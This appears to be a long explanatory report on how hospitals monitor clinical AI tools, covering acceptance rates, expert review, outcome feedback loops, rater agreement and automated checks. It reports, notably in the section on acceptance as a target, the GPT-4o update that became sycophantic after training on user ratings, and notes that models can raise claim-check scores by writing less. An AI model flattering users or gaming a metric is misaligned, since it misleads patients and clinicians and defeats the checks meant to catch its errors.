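Public reviews offer a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) examined medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT. They put a diagnostic question from a medical exam benchmark to each chatbot five times and scored the responses with four automated measures of accuracy and consistency. For one measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses.

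Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the scores were almost unrelated to reviews. Their correlations with positive and negative reviews ranged from −0.04 to 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Reviews correlated strongly with usage, at 0.9999 for positive reviews and 0.97 for negative ones. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that user feedback reflects activity, not accuracy.

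The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Correlations this close to 1 suggest that the study counted reviews, and a popular chatbot will collect more reviews, both positive and negative, than an obscure one. The number of positive reviews could be unrelated to accuracy even if accurate chatbots received better average ratings. There was also little variation in accuracy to detect, since 70% of the chatbots scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the measure that Gemini graded.

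The scores are imperfect. Four of the 1,000 chatbots scored zero on that measure because they refused to give medical advice, which may have been the safest response. When human reviewers checked 300 chatbots, they agreed with the automated scoring in at least 90% of cases. But performance on an exam question may differ from performance in the conversations they reviewed.

Most of these chatbots are consumer products, and their users often lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Hospital clinicians are better able to recognise one. The study is a good reason not to choose a medical chatbot by its reviews, but it provides little evidence about how closely doctors' ratings follow accuracy.

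### When acceptance becomes a target

A hospital that only monitors its acceptance rate will, at worst, misjudge the tool. Acceptances also affect the tool's later outputs if a developer uses them to change it. For example, developers can train an LLM on ratings so that it produces more responses like those that received a thumbs-up. This training rewards anything that wins approval, whether or not it makes the response more accurate.

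In the earlier example of a tool with an error rate of 5%, users rejected 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. A developer could lower the overall rejection rate in several ways:

| Change to the tool | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.5% |
| Half as many errors | 10.75% |
| No errors at all | 10% |
| As many errors, but users reject them no more often than right outputs | 10% |
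| As many errors, but a more agreeable style halves rejections of right outputs | 6.75% |

Hiding every error lowers the rejection rate exactly as much as removing every error, and a more agreeable style lowers it further than either. Training on rejections would therefore mostly push the tool toward a more agreeable style, and the rejection rate would not show whether the tool had corrected an error or users had stopped noticing it.

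OpenAI has documented a non-clinical case of this kind. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

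Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

A clinical tool could change in the same way, but less noticeably. A physician who suspects pneumonia may prefer a summary that emphasises the cough and fever over one that highlights a clot in the leg. If the developer trains on those preferences, later summaries may increasingly confirm what the physician already believes, and she would probably find them clearer and more relevant.

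Alerts that don't use machine learning can go wrong in the same way. If a committee switched off the alerts that clinicians override most, it would remove many useless ones, but it could also remove alerts about the most dangerous drug interactions. Clinicians at the hospital with the new ordering system usually overrode those alerts without good reason.

Acceptances can also become part of the standard used for testing. Besides the chat window, ChatEHR runs fixed tasks, such as identifying patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians record whether they agree with each suggestion, and they agreed with 81% of those about hospice care. Shah and colleagues report this agreement as a measure of performance and add the clinicians' verdicts to the dataset used to test later versions. If a clinician agrees with a wrong suggestion, the dataset will label it as right, and a better model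 that disagrees will score lower.

### Acceptance as a measure of usability

Developers can fairly reply that an accurate tool does little good if nobody uses it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but one explanation its researchers suggest is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A record of what physicians accepted might have revealed this problem, which an expert review of GPT-4's answers would have missed.

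Users can also recognise real benefits. During ChatEHR's pilot, pathologists could not identify a tumour after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led them to a definitive diagnosis. A thumbs-up from those pathologists would have been good evidence that the tool had helped. Repeated use is also informative, since 729 people used ChatEHR in more than one week and presumably thought it worth their time.

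A high acceptance rate is still hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that when clinicians almost never override a tool, they may be following it uncritically, but it may also be that the model is accurate, the cases are simple, or the software gives them no opportunity to disagree. The review recommends studying override rates alongside clinical audits and not using them alone to judge performance.

Acceptance is most useful for choosing between versions of a tool after a hospital has compared their accuracy. If two layouts of a chart summary have the same content, clinicians' preference for one is a good reason to adopt it. Reviewers should still check whether clinicians notice as many errors in the preferred layout as in the other.

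## How expert reviewers decide whether an output was right

Every error rate in a monitoring programme depends on expert labels. Two physicians reviewing the same chart can label the same output differently because they answer different questions, read different parts of the record, or are influenced by knowing what happened to the patient. A review procedure should remove as many of these differences as possible. The hospital fixes the question and the point in time from which reviewers judge the output, gathers the case records, hides the user's response, has two reviewers label the output independently, settles their disagreements, and records the type and severity of any error.

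### The question and the moment of judgement

Reviewers need a more specific question than "Was this output right?" For a drafted discharge summary, they could ask whether the draft, if the doctor had signed it unedited, would have contained a false statement or left out something the next doctor needs. For a sepsis alert, they might ask whether someone should have assessed the patient for sepsis, given the record when the alert fired. Without an agreed question, one reviewer may mark a summary down for clumsy wording while another counts only factual errors, and the error rate will depend on who reviewed the outputs.

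Reviewers also need a cut-off time for the information they see, because knowing what happened later changes how they judge earlier decisions. In *Using case vignettes*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each case described a patient and the care given, along with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, chosen at random.

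Knowing the outcome can mislead physicians when they judge care. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of physicians called the care adequate when they did not know the outcome, 88% when they read that the patient recovered, and only 44% when they read that the patient turned out to have a perforated appendix. In a chest pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 24% called the care adequate when they read of a good outcome, compared with 8% when they read no outcome. Only a headache case with excellent care got similar ratings whatever the outcome.

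*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* attributes this partly to hindsight, because reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. In the abdominal pain case, physicians' average estimate of the chance of a bad outcome was 15% if they had read no outcome and 32% if they had read the bad one.

Reviewers should see the record only as it stood when the tool produced its output. If the hospital wants to use a later result, such as a biopsy, reviewers can write down what was knowable at the time before they open the result.

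### Assembling the case

The reviewer needs the input exactly as the tool received it, the output exactly as the user saw it, the version of the model and its instructions, and the patient's record up to the cut-off. Without the input, nobody can tell whether the model failed to use a note or never received it. The original output needs to be saved because a language model may write something different if the question is run again. If the version is missing, the hospital may attribute an old model's errors to a new one. Without the record, the reviewer can judge only whether the output is plausible, and will pass a dose that is common but wrong for that patient.

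Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used cases of this kind to audit an early version of AI Consult, an LLM tool that comments on a clinician's notes (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda's quality team took 100 random cases and compared the clinician's notes from before the tool responded, the tool's response and the final notes. The team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Of the 99 responses it could assess, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The team found no unsafe responses, although a sample of 99 could easily miss a problem that affects one response in a hundred.

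The final notes also show whether the clinician followed the advice, which could influence the reviewer's score. A reviewer may assume that a colleague who signed a draft had checked it, and will look harder for a fault after seeing a thumbs-down and an angry comment. The labels would then agree with users' responses more often than they should, making rejections look like a better measure of error than they are. The hospital can avoid this by showing the user's response and any automated check results only after the reviewer has submitted a label.

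### Choosing the standard

A reviewer has to compare the output with something, and the best choice depends on the tool.

| Standard | Suited to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | Summaries, drafted notes, answers about a chart | The record may be wrong or incomplete |
| Later test or outcome | Marks on scans, diagnoses | Only some patients have the test, and treatment may change the outcome |
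| Guideline | Medication alerts, treatment advice | The guideline may not suit the patient or the clinic |
| Panel judgement | Questions with no definitive answer | Reviewers may disagree or share a mistaken belief |

An output can match the source record and still be wrong. The heart drug alert matched the patient's allergy list, but the list recorded a seafood reaction as an iodine allergy. Reviewers can classify this as a data error, since retraining the model would not fix it.

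A reviewer who relies only on guidelines can also miss details of the patient's case. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections as inappropriate even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A reviewer who checked only whether tablets were the recommended treatment would agree with the tool's output.

Panels are useful when the other standards are unavailable, but a hospital should not discard the cases on which panel members disagree. The study of eardrum images kept only the images on which both specialists agreed. This gave it reliable answers but probably removed some of the hardest images. An audit that did the same would tend to underestimate the error rate.

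### When the tool changes the outcome

Patient outcomes become a misleading standard for judging a risk score once clinicians act on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

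Suppose an alert for septic shock fires for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would go into shock, along with 10 of the other 900. Once doctors can see the alert, they prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Alert hidden from doctors | Alert shown to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
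| Alerts that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Shock cases that had an alert | 80% | 50% |

The alert is the same in both columns. A hospital that judged it by outcomes would think the alert had got worse and might switch off a tool that was preventing 30 cases of shock.

A prediction can also look accurate because it led doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain patients with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients go without it and die, so the model looks accurate, and a version retrained on their deaths predicts a 0% chance of survival.

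Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated preventive treatment to see how much it distorts performance figures. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the share of alerts that looked right by about 65%, even though the model's real performance had not changed. They propose a correction:

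share of alerts that are right = P(*D* | *A*) − CE / P(*A*)

Here P(*D* | *A*) is the observed share of patients with an alert who have the outcome, P(*A*) is the share of all patients who have an alert, and CE is the change the tool caused in the overall outcome rate. In the example, CE is −3%, because the tool prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients. The formula gives 10% + 3%/10%, or 40%, which is the true figure.

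It is hard to know whether the tool prevented 30 cases. Ansari and colleagues estimate this from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors use it since the tool was introduced. The estimate assumes that they have measured everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, which nobody can test. A hospital could instead hide the alert for a random group of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this raises ethical concerns once the tool is part of normal care.

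*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) considers using only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. The tool has not altered their outcomes, but most of them had low scores, so their overall results don't represent everyone. The paper shows that a hospital can still look for changes by comparing the outcomes of untreated patients with the same score over time. This works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. It also works if doctors pick out the sicker patients for treatment, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

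For example, doctors may treat the sickest-looking patients among those with a predicted risk of 30%, so only 20% of the untreated ones go into shock. If the doctors keep choosing in the same way, a rise from 20% to 28% shows that the model's predictions have become less reliable, although neither figure is the true risk. Feng and colleagues warn that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery of a problem. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients are left to compare.

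Predictions of hospital readmission have the same problem, because patients with high scores tend to get more follow-up. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the hospital must therefore define in causal terms what it is monitoring. For instance, it could ask how many patients would have returned without the extra follow-up, rather than how many did.

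Experts who review a sepsis alert using the record as it stood when the alert fired avoid much of this difficulty, because that record predates any treatment the alert prompted. They can judge whether the patient needed assessment, but they can't tell from one chart whether a predicted risk of 30% should have been 20%, so risk scores also need a statistical check.

### Two reviewers and one verdict

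Some reviewers are stricter than others. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* assigned one physician to each of 99 cases to compare the AI's summary with a colleague's. The AI's summaries scored 0.78 points higher for accuracy. The reviewers' strictness varied by about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80 points across the ratings. The analysis adjusted for this, but a hospital that assigned each department's cases to a different reviewer could mistake a reviewer's strictness for poor performance by the tool in that department.

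Two reviewers should label each case without seeing each other's answers. If they discuss it first, the junior reviewer may defer to the senior one, and the hospital will never learn that they disagreed. A third expert can settle disagreements by reading both reviewers' reasons and rechecking the record.

The reviewers record the type of error separately from its severity. The type shows what needs fixing: a contradiction of the record, an invented statement, an omission or unsafe advice. Severity shows how urgent the fix is. Penda's single score for the early version of AI Consult combined usefulness with harm, so a score of 3 could describe a response that was irrelevant or one whose good and bad points cancelled out. A short severity scale might look like this:

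| Level | Possible harm if the user had relied on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Wrong date for an old clinic visit |
| 1 | Minor or brief | An unnecessary repeat blood test |
| 2 | Temporary harm that needs treatment | A missed drug that lets blood pressure rise |
| 3 | Permanent harm, danger to life or death | A blood thinner restarted during a bleed |

Suppose a man who normally takes the blood thinner apixaban is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. At 07:00 on the fifth day, the tool drafts a discharge summary that tells him to continue apixaban twice daily. One reviewer labels the draft right, because apixaban is on the list of his regular medicines. The other labels it wrong because a gastroenterologist wrote that he should wait a week before restarting the drug. A third expert resolves the disagreement as follows:

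1. She checks the cut-off. The gastroenterologist wrote the note at 11:30, after the tool had produced the draft, so the note cannot count against it.
2. She looks for earlier evidence. The team stopped apixaban on the first day, and a note from the fourth day says it is on hold. The draft contradicts both, so it is a wrong output, but not for the reason the second reviewer gave.
3. She records the type of error as a contradiction of the record.
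4. She sets the severity. The first reviewer now accepts the error but proposes level 1, since any doctor would notice it. The scale asks what could happen if nobody did, and another bleed could kill the patient, so she records level 3.
5. She keeps both original labels alongside the final one and adds an instruction for future reviews: check whether a listed medicine is on hold.

Without this step, the hospital would have to choose an arbitrary rule for disagreements between reviewers. If it counted an output as wrong whenever either reviewer objected, mistaken objections would inflate the measured error rate. If it required both to object, it would miss errors that only one reviewer found.

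### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. If each calls 90% of outputs right and picks them at random, both will say "right" 81% of the time and "wrong" 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of cases. Kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If these reviewers agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

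*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows that the same 90% agreement can produce very different kappas. The table applies three of the paper's examples to reviews of 100 outputs. The last column shows the share of both reviewers' "wrong" verdicts that the other reviewer agreed with.

| Both say right | They disagree | Both say wrong | Kappa | Agreement on wrong outputs |
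|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.74 | 80% |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | −0.05 | 0% |

Kappa falls as errors become rarer because agreement by chance rises, leaving less room for raters to agree more than chance predicts. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider this a flaw and recommend the B-statistic instead, which stays between 0.85 and 0.90 in all three examples. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* suggests Gwet's AC1 and warns that the usual labels for kappa, such as "fair" or "good", do not apply to AC1.

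For an audit of errors, though, the low kappa in the last row is a useful warning. Between them, the reviewers called ten outputs wrong, but they did not agree on any of them. Reporting only the B-statistic of 0.90 would hide this. A hospital can report the full counts and the agreement on wrong outputs alongside kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low kappa reflects a few isolated disagreements or an inability to agree on what an error is.

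### Physician review at Penda Health

In Penda's later study, physicians reviewed thousands of visits. By then, AI Consult ran in the background and showed a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red warning as clinicians filled in their notes. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could leave their decision unchanged. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians and withheld it from 49 colleagues in the same 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579.

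A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They knew what resources the clinics had, but not that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, using shared examples of each score. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. They also identified specific faults from a list, such as a primary diagnosis that was probably incorrect.

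In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. About a week later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the reviewing physicians.

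The physicians judged the clinicians' care, so the study does not give an error rate for AI Consult's outputs. They also relied only on the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may reflect questions that clinicians without it asked but did not write down.

Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether an error was present, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. The published results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, so rare errors do not explain these low values. At that frequency, a kappa of 0.22 means the two physicians agreed about treatment errors in only about 60% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The pharmacists who reviewed overridden alerts in intensive care reached a kappa of 0.89,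 perhaps because they applied written criteria to one type of alert at a time.

When two physicians disagreed, Korom and colleagues gave each score half the weight rather than deciding which was right. This is reasonable for comparing two large groups, since random scoring mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller. It would not work for judging an individual output, which would be labelled half wrong.

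Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the tool's last response in any category was still a red warning. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for the group without access, for whom AI Consult ran silently. Penda's leaders reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound. They said a warning might go unresolved because the clinician had not seen it, had not read it, or had decided against it.

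Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. The independent physicians also found a larger reduction in treatment errors after these changes (13%) than in the first month (4%), which suggests that the pressure on clinicians had not simply taught them to meet the software's criteria.

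Their scores show how much an unresolved warning reveals about the care, counting warnings that clinicians without the tool never saw:

| Tool's final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Physicians found treatment errors more often in visits where the treatment was left in red, but they found none in about a third of those visits, and they did find errors in about a third of the visits left in green. Error rates in choosing tests did not differ significantly by colour. When the physicians did find an error, it may not have been the one the tool had warned about. To measure the tool's accuracy, they would have had to judge its warnings directly.

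Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult repeatedly generated advice to check the child's breathing and give oxygen. The clinician may never have seen this advice because the tool did not yet display warnings reliably. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool, whose output was hidden from clinicians, generated advice to examine the heart and lungs more closely. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable, but they already knew the patients had died. They found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, although staff reports miss most of the harm that chart reviews find.

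### A lighter check for drafted notes

Many clinics can't organise a panel. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) proposes a simpler check for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. For about 1 note in 20, the clinician writes or dictates a brief version of their own before looking at the draft, then compares the two.

The order matters most for omissions. A doctor who starts from the draft can easily miss that it leaves out, for example, a patient's worry about losing her job. Ekstrom expects the comparison to reveal gradual losses of this kind, especially in what patients say about their circumstances and how they explain their illness.

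Nobody has yet shown how many errors this check finds. The clinician's version comes from memory and may have omissions, so a difference between the two notes does not show which is wrong. Clinicians might also choose short, simple visits for this check, but the clinic could prevent this by having software pick visits at random. Ekstrom separately recommends extra checks of complex conversations, such as those in which a patient learns of a serious diagnosis. Results from those visits should not go into the same average, because they would make the ordinary error rate look too high.

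### Reviewer hours

Human evaluators took an average of ten minutes to review each AI-written summary in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. Just reading the record can take most of that time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of about seven minutes to read and absorb a simulated primary care record, with times ranging from under two minutes to twenty. The record of a long hospital stay would probably take longer.

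At ten minutes per label, two reviewers need about 33 hours in total to label 100 summaries each. If they disagree on 15 and a third expert spends fifteen minutes on each of those, the total is about 37 hours, not counting the time to assemble the cases. Having one reviewer label every summary and a second label only a quarter of them, roughly as Penda did, would take about 21 hours. That is enough to measure how closely the reviewers agree, but three quarters of the labels would depend on one person's judgement. At the same pace, Penda's 7,053 ratings would have taken nearly 1,200 hours.

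## What automated checks catch and miss

Experts can't spend ten minutes on every output of a tool that produces thousands a month, but software can test them all. An *automated check* is any such test, from a count of failed jobs to a language model that grades another model's answers. A *flagged output* is one that a check marks as possibly wrong. Simple checks find faults that somebody described in advance. More complex checks are meant to judge outputs as an expert reviewer would, but they are sometimes wrong, and a hospital has to know how often before it can interpret a flag.

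### Logs, rules and inputs

The easiest check uses records the software already keeps. Staff can compare the expected number of outputs with the actual number, and look for error codes, slow responses and answers that stop mid-sentence. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, had language models play a doctor facing a demanding patient. They dropped five models because technical failures had cut too many conversations short. For one of the five, 32 of 75 conversations ended early. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, asked physicians to review 90 answers to clinical questions and had to discard 21 that were cut off or otherwise impossible to judge. A rule that looks for an unfinished last sentence might have found many of them before the physicians' review.

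A right answer and a wrong one of the same length look the same in a log. A log may also record what the model generated but not whether it was displayed. At Penda, AI Consult generated advice to give oxygen to the infant who later died, but the clinician may never have seen it. This would have appeared as a success in a log of the model's output, so the check should cover what reached the screen.

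Rules compare an output with fixed limits or with fields in the record. They can block a summary whose patient number differs from that of the open chart, flag a 40-gram dose of paracetamol, or reject a discharge letter with no allergy section. A rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can read why. But it finds only the faults that the people who wrote it thought of. A dose limit won't catch a summary that replaces a patient's usual dose with another normal one. After the apixaban case, a hospital could write a rule that flags any instruction to continue a drug that is on hold, but probably nobody would have written it before. Very strict rules recreate the problem of useless alerts, this time for the reviewers.

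Another check compares this month's inputs, such as patients' ages, the length of their notes, the share of missing laboratory values and the make of scanner, with those from a reference period. If a laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, the numbers increase almost ninetyfold, and a risk score designed for the old unit will classify healthy kidneys as failing. The comparison needs no expert labels, so it can run every night. But it can't show whether accuracy has changed. The tool may be just as accurate for an older group of patients, and a vendor can change its accuracy by replacing the model while the inputs stay the same.

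### Rerunning cases with known answers

To catch a change in the model, a hospital can keep a fixed set of expert-labelled cases and rerun them after each update to the model, its instructions or the way it retrieves notes. This is straightforward for a tool that detects brain bleeds, because each scan either contains a bleed or doesn't, so the new version's answers can be checked against the same labels.

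Text is harder because an expert label applies to one summary, and the new version will produce a different one. Reviewers therefore need to record facts about the case as well as a verdict on the old summary. For the man with the bleeding ulcer, they would note that any acceptable summary must include the fact that apixaban is on hold. Software or a person can then look for that fact in the new summary.

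Language models also vary from one run to the next. Afrasyab put 40 questions to two models five times each, under two sets of instructions, and had another model label the answers safe or unsafe. All five labels matched in 68% of cases, although the overall difference between the two sets of instructions stayed large in every run. If a single case changes from right to wrong after an update, the change may therefore be due to chance. Running each case several times and comparing the totals is more informative than comparing single runs.

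The fixed set of test cases can't cover drugs or note templates introduced since it was written. If developers adjust the tool until it passes, they may improve its answers only to those cases. A hospital that reruns the set only after announced updates will miss the unannounced ones, so it makes sense to run it on a schedule too.

### Agreement between models

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, a software version of a second opinion for monitoring AI that detects brain bleeds. Five neural networks with different architectures analyze the same CT scan as the main model and check for a bleed. Agreement is the percentage of the five that match the main model's result, so three matches give 60%. Radiologists can be more confident in the main model's result when agreement is high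 and examine the scan more closely when it is low. The method doesn't require access to the commercial product's internals, which vendors rarely give.

The researchers trained the submodels on 18,370 scans from a public competition, then tested the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, using a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| | Main model right | Main model wrong | Share wrong |
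|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The main model was about four times as likely to be wrong on a scan where the models disagreed, so agreement is useful for ranking scans for review. But all five submodels agreed with the main model on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. The published counts imply that the main model missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and reported 60 that weren't there. All five submodels made the same mistake on 117 of the missed bleeds and 21 of the false reports.

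This would almost never happen if the models made their mistakes independently. Even if each submodel were wrong on 40% of scans, five independent ones would all repeat only about 1% of the main model's errors, or about 6 of the 592. The models share errors because some scans are hard for all of them. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Among scans with a bleed, the bleed's volume influenced agreement most. So agreement partly measures how easy a scan is, and this check is weakest for the missed bleeds that most need a second opinion.

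The researchers warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. Similar training data may make this problem worse. All five submodels were trained on the same public dataset, and the researchers could not find out whether the commercial detector had been trained on it too. When they repeated the test with an open-source detector, they trained it on one half of the dataset and the submodels on the other. A hospital that buys a monitor from the vendor of its main tool should ask how much training data the two share.

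How much the flags help also depends on how common bleeds are. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy, which the researchers calculated by assuming that radiologists would correct every error on a flagged scan. It also shows the rate of needless flags on scans that the main model had read correctly.

| Scans with a bleed | Main model reported a bleed | Main model reported no bleed |
|---|---|---|
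| 30% | 4.7% gain, 0.89% needless | 3.4% gain, 1.1% needless |
| 15% | 11% gain, 0.45% needless | 1.4% gain, 1.3% needless |
| 5% | 38% gain, 0.14% needless | 0.41% gain, 1.4% needless |

When bleeds are rare, a large share of the main model's positive reports are false, so flags on those reports catch many errors. Its negative reports are then almost all correct (98% at the lowest bleed rate), so flags on those mostly waste the radiologist's time. At Stanford, 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 7% of scans from the emergency units, so one hospital may need different cut-offs in different departments.

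Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months, because a drop could indicate new scanners or different patients. This tracking would miss any change that caused all six models to make the same errors. It could also raise false alarms, since agreement on scans without a bleed depended partly on the patient's age and the angle of the head. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's performance varied by gender, age and race, which an average over all patients would hide.

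Building such a monitor takes thousands of labelled scans for each task, although the benefit levelled off after about 10,000. For text, a less demanding method compares several answers to the same question, on the assumption that invented details will vary. It misses an invented drug name if the model repeats it in every answer. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tried two such methods on replies from mental-health chatbots. SelfCheckGPT found 17% of the hallucinations. SAC3 reached 90% accuracy by passing every reply, so it found none.

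### Claim checking

A chart summary may contain thirty statements, of which two are wrong, and a single verdict on the whole text doesn't show which two. Claim checking judges each statement separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a widely used version for short biographies written by language models. They split each biography into single facts and looked for each fact in Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is a simple proportion:

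score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the text

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. The score measures agreement with a chosen source, whether or not that source is right. It also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, applied the idea to hospital records, with the patient's own notes in place of Wikipedia. Their system works in four steps:

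1. A language model splits the summary into claims that each state one thing.
2. The same model splits the patient's notes into statements, which the system stores in a searchable database with the type, author and time of each note.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves the statements closest to it in meaning or wording, up to 50 in the best version.
4. The model compares the claim with those statements and labels it supported, not supported (contradicted, or only partly backed) or not addressed (absent from the notes).

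One of their examples is a short summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split it into 30 claims and labelled 27 of them supported, 2 not supported and 1 not addressed. These are four of the 30:

| Claim in the summary | What the retrieved notes contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | A physician's note recording COPD | Supported |
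| Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock | Nursing notes saying that the tube was for a procedure and came out soon afterwards | Not supported |
| He had a history of cardiomyopathy | Other serious heart problems, but no cardiomyopathy | Not supported |
| He was vomiting on arrival | Nothing about vomiting | Not addressed |

A busy doctor would easily miss an error like the one in the second row, because the man did have septic shock and was on a ventilator, and only the connection between the two was wrong.

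Suppose he was also allergic to penicillin and the summary didn't mention it. VeriFact checks only the claims a summary makes, so the score would still be 27 out of 30. Deleting the three doubtful claims would raise the score to 100%, and so would deleting everything except his age. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less. A hospital can catch some omissions by listing what every summary must contain, such as allergies and drugs on hold, and searching the summary for each item, but this misses omissions of anything that isn't on the list.

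A claim that repeats an error in the record also passes. A physician's note supports the claim about COPD, but if that physician had copied the diagnosis from an outdated note, the claim would be false and VeriFact would still label it supported. Chung and colleagues point out that correcting a mistake in a newer note doesn't remove it from older ones, where the search can still find it. The record then contradicts itself, and the verdict depends on which statements the search returns. In the apixaban case, the medication list supported the instruction to continue the drug, but a note from the day before contradicted it. FActScore assumes its source contains no such conflicts, which is fairly safe for Wikipedia biographies but much less so for a hospital chart.

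Splitting the text can create errors too. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of heart disease, lung disease or an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each one. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. The paper suggests that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician.

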